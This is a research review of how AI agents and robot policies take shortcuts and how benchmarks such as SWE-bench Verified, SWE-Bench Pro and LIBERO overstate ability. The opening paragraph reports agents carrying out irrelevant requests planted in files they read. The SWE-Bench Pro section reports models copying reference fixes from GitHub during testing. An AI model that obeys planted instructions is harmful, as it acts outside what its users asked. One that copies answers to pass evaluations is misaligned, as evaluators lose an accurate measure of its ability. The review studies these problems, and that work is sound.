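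In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind. They removed necessary details from command-line tasks and put them in a file or command output that the agent was likely to see, next to an irrelevant request, such as creating a marker file. After seeing the missing detail, ten agents completed between 57% and 85% of the tasks they could solve with full instructions. Agents evidently do use what they find when they need it to finish a task. GPT-5.5, which had the highest completion rate, also carried out 73% of the irrelevant requests it saw, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 6%. An agent that obeys every file it reads would appear curious in Engländer and colleagues' test but would be dangerous to use.

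Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity, by which they mean recognising and investigating unexpected but relevant observations. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that keep improving a model of their environment as they act. The evidence better fits a narrower description, that these agents often fail to follow up a useful discovery that their task doesn't require.

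### Instructions cut to keywords

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the task instructions. In ALFWorld and SciWorld they deleted words, so an order to cool the bread and put it on the countertop became "cool bread countertop". In WebShop they added contradictions, such as a request for both a loose fit and a slim fit. They told the agent in the prompt that it could ask a question if the task was unclear.

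Liu and colleagues sampled five responses to the original instruction and five to a damaged version, and counted a "hit" when an action given for the damaged instruction also appeared among the responses to the original. GPT-5.4's hit rate was 84.9% in ALFWorld, 43.2% in SciWorld and 82.1% in WebShop. None of the eight models asked a question in more than 7.3% of cases. Liu and colleagues use "task insensitivity" for the tendency to apply a familiar pattern whatever the instruction.

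That reading is too harsh for ALFWorld. Only one of the game's six goal types fits "cool bread countertop". GPT-5.4 had the highest hit rate there and Llama 3 8B the lowest (59.1%), as expected if hits came from understanding the keywords. Many actions, such as walking to a countertop, also suit several goals. The hit rate has no baseline for how often an agent would take the same action under an unrelated instruction. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), which studies agents whose most reliable tool silently changes, provides a baseline by pairing every change with a run in which nothing changes.

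In later experiments, Liu and colleagues let agents attempt whole tasks with corrupted instructions and scored them against the original goal. An agent that asked about a missing requirement received the full instruction. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6-Sol, with 150 runs in each condition.

| Environment | Success, full instruction | Success, damaged, questions allowed | Success, damaged, no questions | Runs without a question, when allowed |
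|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 94.7 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| SciWorld | 84.0 | 52.0 | 35.3 | 78.7 |
| WebShop | 36.0 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 100.0 |

In ALFWorld the agent never asked and almost always guessed correctly, so a question would have wasted the user's time. But in SciWorld some of the missing information can't be guessed. In one task, the original instruction is to put materials that melt above 150°C in a red box and the rest in a green one, but the damaged version has only "the box" in both places. Of the 62 tasks that GPT-5.6-Sol completed with the full instruction but failed with the damaged one, it asked nothing in 59. The single-action hit rate doesn't distinguish these failures to ask from good guesses.

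A more extreme version replaced the instruction with "xxxx" partway through a task. When the history pointed to a next step, such as heating food the agent had just carried to a microwave, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 1,037 of 1,040 ALFWorld responses. When the history did not, the agent acted in only 101 of 350 responses in ALFWorld and 10 of 570 in SciWorld, so it can refrain from acting when it doesn't know the goal. In WebShop, however, it chose an action in 446 of 500 such cases and acknowledged the missing request in 13 of them.

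### A new task, the old action

If the instruction is replaced with a different but complete one, an agent that still takes the old action can't be making a reasonable guess. Liu and colleagues built 458 such pairs and replayed them to check that the old action violated the new goal and that the new goal was still achievable. They then fine-tuned seven models on recorded solutions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which four of these models took the old action under the new instruction, before training and after 800 training steps.

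| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

This is the strongest evidence in either study that training can teach a routine, and it fits the trained agents' repeated use of action names that no longer worked in Gu and colleagues' audit. Formatting could explain part of the increase, because an unreadable answer counts as not taking the old action, and untrained models probably produce more unreadable answers. But most of the ALFWorld increase came after the first 20 steps. The percentages are also not failure rates for whole tasks, because an old action may be reversible.

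Having the agent repeat its instruction didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on recordings that restated the task before every action. In one ALFWorld response, the model correctly restated that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, then moved the first one to a drawer.

They suspect that training favours the current observation because it changes at every step, while the instruction stays the same throughout a task. The models' attention (the weight they give to each part of the prompt) shifted from the instruction to the observation during training. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since attention weights don't establish what caused an action.

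### Penalising indifference to the task

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. For each recorded response, they swap in a similar instruction from the training set and compute

ρ = NLL(response | swapped task) / NLL(response | original task)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the response, and a higher value means that the model finds the response less likely. A ratio near 1 means that the instruction hardly matters. The training loss is then

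loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 · max(0, log ρ_ref − log ρ)

where ρ_ref is the ratio for a frozen copy of the model from before training. Suppose that copy has values of 1.0 and 0.5, so ρ_ref is 2. If the trained model has 0.12 and 0.10, its ratio is only 1.2 and the penalty is about 0.51 before weighting. At 0.20 and 0.10 the penalty disappears.

That target is lenient because an NLL of 0.20 still corresponds to an average probability of about 82% for each piece of the old response, compared with 90% under the correct instruction.

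The method nevertheless raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on task types absent from its training, from 57.9% to 65.1% in ALFWorld, from 32.4% to 37.0% in SciWorld, and from 50.9% to 55.9% in WebShop, averaged over three training runs. A related method for reinforcement learning cut Qwen3-4B's repetition of old ALFWorld actions from 12.6% to 8.6%, still above the 1.4% measured before training.

### Reasoning that would suit any task

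Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, look for the same indifference in an agent's written reasoning. They trained small models, mostly with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks. The reasoning drifted towards stock text that no longer depended on the input, which they call template collapse. Developers often monitor training through entropy, a measure of variety, but entropy can miss this problem:

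H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is its variety when the input stays the same. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. An agent that picks at random from twenty stock paragraphs produces varied reasoning for every input, but the mutual information is zero.

Wang and colleagues estimate this quantity with a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning, compute how likely the model would be to write it in response to each input in a batch, and check whether the true input gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, reasoning that doesn't depend on the input would match 1.56% of the time by chance. During training, matching accuracy fell well before task success did.

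A related score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success across training runs, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. The link is modest and does not always hold. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one training change raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

The matching test also checks only the agent's reasoning, not its next action. The agent that restated the cellphone task and then chose the drawer would probably pass, because its reasoning mentions both the phones and the safe.

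## SWE-bench Verified with the repository disguised

SWE-bench Verified tests whether coding agents can repair real bugs in well-known open-source software. The code, bug reports and original repairs are all public, so a model may have seen the answers during training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the code, mainly by changing the names in it, to test how much agents depend on having seen it before. Four agents scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised version. Reliance on remembered answers could explain some of that drop, but the disguise also removed cues that any engineer would use.

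### How the benchmark works

Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or request) posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's repository (all its code files) as it was before the issue was fixed. It can search, read, run and edit the code, and it submits the changed lines as a patch.

Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some failed before the original repair and should now pass. Others passed before the repair and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

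The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, including Django, a toolkit for building websites. Many tasks were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) blames flawed tests and contamination.

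To check the tests, engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct repair didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working repair that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour not described in the issue.

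The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for their difficulty. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only a little above the best score at the time.

Flawed tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter, "edit_only", that the issue didn't clearly specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". This knowledge of later Django versions couldn't have come from the issue or the old code.

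OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could know only from memory. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of the original fix or the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce a change to Django's username rules, including the line numbers.

OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks. The examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how often a model uses a remembered fix when it is asked to solve a task rather than recite the fix.

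### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. The models had to name a file that the original repair had changed. The table shows the results, in per cent, for o3, the most accurate model on SWE-bench Verified. The last column excludes issues that mention file paths or import statements.

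| Source of the issues | Number of issues | Correct file | Correct file, no paths in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76 | 70 |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 69 | 63 |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59 | 50 |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 55 | 47 |

An experienced Django developer could often guess the file, so a correct answer alone doesn't show memorization. The evidence for memorization is the 17-point drop on newer issues from the same projects. But OpenAI chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which probably also make the faulty file easier to guess.

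Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards the 12 projects in SWE-bench, but their results don't support this very well. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 50.0% on newer issues from those projects and 50.4% on issues from other popular projects. (The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest score on other projects, but its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.) The models seem to have had an advantage on the benchmark's own issues, but not on newer issues from the same projects.

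In another test, the models saw the code just before each changed passage and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, though some of these passages may be short enough to guess.

### How much does contamination raise the score?

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by removing tasks that a model had probably seen. They counted a task as contaminated if the model could complete rare strings from the repository, a sign that the repository was in its training data, and if the repaired code was still in the project when that training data ended.

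The ten best submissions on the public leaderboard as of October 2025 lost between 5.2% and 11.8% of their scores when the probably contaminated tasks were excluded. The top submission solved 394 of all 500 tasks (78.8%), including 264 of the 326 probably contaminated tasks (81.0%) and 130 of the 174 remaining ones (74.7%). The 6.3-point difference between the two groups is only about 1.6 standard errors, though the other nine submissions also did worse on the remaining tasks.

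Models from 2023 lost 42.5% of their score, compared with 5.2% for models from 2025. On repairs that would take a person one to four hours, all ten leading submissions lost more than 20%. But the benchmark has only 42 such tasks, and at most 25 remained after the removal, so one or two repairs can change the result a lot.

This method could underestimate contamination because it counts a repair as clean if developers later rewrote it, even though the model may have seen the repair in an older copy of the project. The tasks it counts as clean may also differ in difficulty from the others, because they come from code that has changed more since the repair. Testing an agent on the same tasks with and without the disguise avoids this difference in difficulty.

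### Four levels of disguise

Chen and colleagues call their method SchrodingerRepo. It can apply four changes separately or together:

| Level | What changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wording of the issue | The issue |
| 2 | The names of files, folders, classes and functions | The whole repository |
| 3 | The order of functions and classes within a file | Files that the original repair changed |
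| 4 | The code itself, which still behaves as before | Code that the original repair changed |

At level 2, a program collects the project's own names, leaving out Python's own vocabulary and names from outside libraries. It splits each name into parts and replaces each part. Django's QuerySet, which represents a set of database results, becomes LedgerSuite, and "Query" also becomes "Ledger" in every other name that contains it.

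The renaming is reversible and uses a translation layer like the one in Gu and colleagues' audit. The real repository keeps its original names, so the original tests still work. The layer also translates the issue, so a function has the same new name in the issue and the code.

At level 3, a program finds which definitions depend on others and shuffles the definitions without breaking the code. At level 4, a language model rewrites the code around the bug without fixing it.

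Chen and colleagues checked that the bug was still present after these changes. They kept a reordered or rewritten version only if all the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. For level 1, a second language model compared the new issue with the original, and an engineer approved it. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and found that both versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information.

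These are good checks that the task is still the same. They can't show that the bug is equally easy to find, because the tests would give the same results even if every name in the project were nonsense.

### How far the scores fell

The agents all used the same simple harness and could take up to 250 actions per task. The table shows the percentage of the 500 tasks each agent solved.

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
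|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Level 1: issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Level 2: names changed | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Level 3: code reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Level 4: code rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four levels | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |
| Score gap, all four levels | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%. But it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of contamination, so its 14.4-point drop isn't comparable with the other models' drops.

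Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four levels together. GPT-5.4-mini also lost a few points from reordering and rewriting. These two levels changed only the code involved in the original repair, so their small effects don't show how agents would cope with a completely reorganised project.

Rewording the issue hardly changed the scores, but it raised DeepSeek-v4-Flash's average number of actions from 46 to 62. The reworded issue could still contain the project's familiar names, so the result doesn't rule out that an agent recognised the bug and remembered the repair.

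Chen and colleagues say each disguised score is an average over three differently disguised versions. But all 15 disguised scores in the table equal a whole number of tasks out of 500, which would be very unlikely for averages of three runs, so they may come from single runs. The drops from renaming are still too large to plausibly be chance, but differences of one or two points deserve little weight.

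### More time spent searching

With all four levels applied, the average number of actions rose from 11.3 to 19.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46.2 to 99.8 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Over 80% of the extra actions were exploration, such as listing folders, searching, reading files and running code to see what it does, and the rest were editing and testing. The paper doesn't give the share of exploration in the original runs, so it is hard to say whether the agents changed their approach or just did more of everything.

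One Django task illustrates the extra work. Django automatically creates a get_FOO_display method for certain fields, and a bug made this method overwrite a user-written method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent listed the files and then searched for the method in django/db/models, where it found the faulty code almost at once. It finished in 37 actions.

In the disguised repository, the folder was called storage_engine/object_models and the method followed the pattern render_FOO_label. The agent listed the Python files, searched the source code and tests, and found the right place. It then kept checking related code and configuration files and built a small example to reproduce the bug. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

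That agent came within 33 actions of the limit. Others may have run out of actions before finishing, so some of the lost points may reflect slower work rather than an inability to repair the bug. Giving the agents a higher limit would show how many points were lost this way.

### The control on 110 newer tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether disguised code is simply harder for everyone by applying all four levels to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, so the model couldn't have seen the repairs in training. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The researchers conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks intrinsically harder.

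The sample is too small to support that conclusion firmly. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or about 24% of its score. The same proportional loss here would be

17.27 × (11.2 / 46.8) ≈ 4.1 points

which is four or five tasks. The standard error of a score of 17.27% on 110 tasks is

√(0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) ≈ 3.6 points

So the loss that the control needs to rule out is about the size of the sampling error in a single score.

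Results for each task would help, because both versions use the same tasks. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini solved the same 19 tasks both times. If the disguise gave each solved task a 24% chance of failing, the chance of losing none of the 19 would be 0.76¹⁹, or about 0.5%, so solving the same 19 would be strong evidence that the disguise did little harm. If the model instead lost 10 of the 19 and solved 10 others, its score would still be the same, but the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and a real loss of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

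The newer tasks also come from different projects. *SWE-rebench* (2025), the benchmark that supplied them, drew its first 294 tasks from 169 repositories, while SWE-bench uses 12 well-known ones. GPT-5.4-mini may therefore have been unfamiliar with the projects as well as the repairs, and the control can't separate the effects of the two.

The number of actions is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. The disguise raised it by 8% on the newer tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If unhelpful names were the main problem, the agent should have needed many more actions on both. But GPT-5.4-mini failed most of the newer tasks even with the original names, so it may have gained little from them. The control is suggestive, and it covers only one model.

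### Memory, familiarity and helpful names

The disguise can remove three different advantages:

- **Memory of the repair.** The agent has seen the patch and can reproduce it. This is contamination, and it is useless for a new bug.
- **Familiarity with the project.** The agent knows that Django keeps its database code in django/db/models. This helps with new Django bugs but not with a company's private code.
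- **Helpful names.** "QuerySet" tells any programmer that the code has something to do with queries, while "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting. Using good names is an ordinary part of reading code, so an agent that does worse without them isn't taking a shortcut.

Different sets of tasks could separate these advantages. The table shows which ones an agent could have before the disguise.

| Tasks | Memory of the repair | Familiarity with the project | Helpful names |
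|---|---|---|---|
| Old issues from famous projects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New issues from the same projects | No | Yes | Yes |
| New issues from unfamiliar projects | No | No | Yes |

SWE-bench Verified belongs in the top row, and the 110-task control is probably closest to the bottom one. The middle row is missing. If the disguise lowered an agent's score by 11 points on old Django issues and by 6 on new ones of similar difficulty, memory of the repairs would be a good explanation for the 5-point difference.

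Before Chen and colleagues' main experiment, experts showed each model task descriptions piece by piece, without the code, and recorded what it recalled. Each model showed signs of contamination on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. If memory of repairs causes the losses, the losses should be largest on the tasks where a model recalled those details. Chen and colleagues don't make this comparison, though they already have some of the data for it.

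They also disguised three projects from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. SWE-QA has no bugs to repair, so GPT-5.4-mini's loss probably has more to do with familiarity or helpful names than with remembered patches.

A gentler renaming would use unfamiliar names that still describe what the code does, such as "LookupResults" for QuerySet. Engineers who had never worked on Django could also attempt both versions, like the human players in the altered Atari games. If they slowed down as much as the agents, the agents' loss would be weak evidence of shortcuts.

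### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to resist contamination. It has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks and 858 private ones come from open-source projects whose licences create legal obstacles to commercial use, which the designers hoped would keep the code out of training data. The other 276 come from code they bought from startups. The repairs are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 107 changed lines across four files.

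OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete patch from memory. But the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 the company withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Investigator agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249 in a separate review.

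A model can score 80.3% even though 30% of the tasks are broken, because not every flaw makes a task harder. Some tests are so weak that incomplete repairs pass, and others demand unstated details that a model might guess or remember. Ganhotra (*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had attached warnings about memorisation to their own SWE-Bench Pro results.

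Agents could also look up the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had solved 351 tasks by copying the reference solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds, so copying had inflated its score but was often unnecessary.

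Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Whenever they corrected an instruction, an engineer who hadn't seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. They also cut off the agents' internet access. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the tasks. Flaws in the benchmark had clearly caused some of the earlier failures, since all the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18 tasks that no agent had solved before their instructions were corrected.

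The 99.4% could still include remembered answers, because the public repairs are older than the models and blocking the internet doesn't erase what a model learned in training. The startups' private code is a cleaner test, since models are unlikely to have seen the repairs or the projects. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of business software, but unfamiliar code could also produce it.

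## Robot-arm policies when objects, cameras or instructions change

In LIBERO, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, models usually train on the same tasks they are tested on, with only small changes to the objects' starting positions. Two audits from 2025 made much larger changes to the scenes and instructions. Models that had completed over 90% of the tasks often failed every attempt after an object was moved, and some made their usual movement even when the instruction was nonsense.

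### How LIBERO works

LIBERO tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. OpenVLA, for example, controls the arm and gripper by outputting seven numbers per step, each from 256 possible values.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created 130 tasks and had people steer the simulated arm through each one 50 times. Models learn by copying these demonstrations. Most published scores come from four suites of ten tasks:

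| Suite | What differs between the tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The location of the bowl to pick up | Put the bowl next to the cookie box on the plate |
| Object | The object to pick up | Put the butter in the basket |
| Goal | The goal, while the scene stays the same | Turn on the stove |
| Long | Several things at once, over more steps | Put both moka pots on the stove |

Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another. Testing the robot on old tasks makes sense in that setting because it shows whether the robot has forgotten them. Later researchers used the same tasks to compare models' general ability, but the test is too similar to the training for that purpose. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are identical in training and testing.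 In one of LIBERO's scene files, the bowl always starts within a square 0.05 units wide (5 cm, if the units are metres).

### Repainting a cup and moving a cup

If an auditor repaints a cup, the movement shown in the demonstrations will still pick it up. A lower score after repainting therefore suggests that the robot took a shortcut by relying on the old colour. A steady score is only weak evidence that the robot avoided shortcuts, because a robot that repeated the demonstrated movement without checking the object would also pass.

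If the auditor moves the cup, repeating the old movement will miss it, so a steady score is good evidence of a transferable skill. A lower score may only mean that the robot never learned to reach the new spot. Moving the camera is harder to interpret because the same arm movement still works, but the robot has to work it out from a picture it has never seen.

### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues tested three models, with 50 attempts per task. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from the 40 task scores on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* because a few of the published averages don't match those scores.

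| Version | Does the old movement still work? | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 97.1 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Objects look different | Yes | 95.8 | 90.4 | 95.9 |
| Instruction reworded | Yes | 97.5 | 92.2 | 95.7 |
| New surroundings | Mostly | 67.6 | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| Objects moved | No | 0.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |
| Different task | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The "OpenVLA" here is probably OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version. The second audit measured 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and only 76.5% for the original OpenVLA.

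When the surroundings changed, OpenVLA failed every attempt in the Object suite but still scored between 85% and 97% in the other three. The replacement scene for the Object suite may also have changed something physical, such as the height of the surface.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high original scores mostly reflect rote memorisation, but the zero scores for moved objects don't establish this on their own. In a separate test, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, which is four times the width of the bowl's starting square. No demonstration of the task showed the arm reaching that far from the usual spot. Failing there is a serious weakness in a robot, but it could reflect a missing skill rather than a shortcut.

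The average for π0.5 also obscures large differences between tasks. When objects were moved, it succeeded in at least 88% of attempts on seven of the 40 tasks and in none on 25 others. Some objects may have been moved to places where a movement it had already learned would work.

The arm's path is better evidence of memorisation. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the arm followed nearly the same path after they moved the target, replaced it with an unrelated object or removed it. A robot that was tracking the target should have behaved differently at least when the target was gone. They don't report how often this happened.

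### LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
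| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
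| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 |

Changes to the camera and to the arm's starting pose lowered performance the most. Some changes moved the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance, although Fei and colleagues call their changes modest.

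The researchers moved only the external camera, and many of the models also had a camera on the robot's wrist. After the move, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7%, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. When the researchers blacked out the external view, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks. With both views black, success fell to nearly zero. The models therefore depended on what the cameras showed, so "memorisation" has to mean something looser than blindly replaying a movement, such as recognising a familiar scene and making the movement that goes with it.

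The layout column combines two different changes, added clutter and a moved target, which Fei and colleagues also tested separately. For five models, including π0 and UniVLA, clutter lowered the score only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot.

Combining changes lowered scores further. In another test, OpenVLA-OFT scored 57.3% with a moved camera and 39.1% with a new starting pose. With both changes it scored 19.1%, below the roughly 23% expected if each had cut success by the same proportion as it did alone.

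### Asked for butter, the robot fetches soup

Rewording the instruction had one of the smallest average effects, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the robots weren't using the instruction. They tested this by asking for a different object in the same scene.

One scene in the Object suite contains alphabet soup, butter and a basket. Its training task is to put the soup in the basket, and all 50 demonstrations show the arm doing this. For the test, the researchers changed the instruction to "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" and counted only the butter as a success. The arm still put the soup in the basket. In another scene, a robot was asked for tomato sauce but fetched butter, as it had in training. The success rate with the new targets was close to zero.

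The robot carried out the old task from start to finish, which suggests that the scene rather than the instruction determined its choice. The success rate alone couldn't show this, because the robot would also have failed if it had understood the request but missed the butter, which was in a different place from the soup.

The training data explain how this could happen. Write S for the scene and L for the instruction. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, then

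H(L | S) = 0

where H measures how uncertain the instruction is for someone who can see the scene. The instruction adds nothing, and a model that ignores it can copy the demonstrations just as well as one that reads it. *LangForce* (2026) calls this a vision shortcut. In the Goal suite, ten equally common instructions share one scene, so

H(L | S) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

A model that ignored the instruction there would do the right task only about one time in ten.

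### Do the robots ignore language?

Fei and colleagues' results for separate suites cast doubt on their conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% in the Object suite, where it doesn't need them, and 53.2% in the Goal suite, where it does. Rewording would be unlikely to lower the Goal score if the model ignored the instructions.

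Some of the rewordings would also puzzle a person. In one version of "push the plate to the front of the stove", the plate became a "flat surface used for holding food" and the stove an "area designated for cooking heat adjustment". Zhou and colleagues made smaller changes, such as "grab" for "pick up", and their OpenVLA still scored 98% on the Goal suite.

The models may use the instruction more as a label for a familiar task than as a description of what to do. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that robots learned no better from full task descriptions than from task ID numbers. A label is enough to choose among ten familiar tasks, but it's little help with a new one. This might explain why a robot in Zhou and colleagues' study could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

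Removing the instruction should lower scores most in suites where the scene doesn't reveal the task. Zhou and colleagues replaced an Object-suite instruction with "xxx", and the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank for OpenVLA-OFT and found almost no change in the Object suite. They report a significant drop only in the Long suite, which is hard to explain because a robot with no instruction should have no way to select the right one of the Goal suite's ten goals, unless small differences between the scenes reveal it.

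*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) repeated this kind of test over 21,350 attempts, degrading the instruction in steps until it was gibberish or blank. In the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 61 to 64% of attempts with unreadable instructions, but it nearly always succeeded at some tasks and nearly always failed at others. π0.5 continued to use the instruction even in the Object suite, so training on LIBERO's scenes does not inevitably make a policy ignore language.

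*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines the opposite shortcut, in which a robot's instructions override its visual input. Given the instruction "put the bowl on the stove", such a robot might reach for the bowl's usual place even after someone had moved it.

### Retraining on varied scenes

Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. The table gives its percentage success rates on their final set of 10,030 altered tasks, which excludes tasks that were easy for most models.

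| Change | Before | After | Included in the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | Yes |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | Clutter only |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | Yes |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | Yes |
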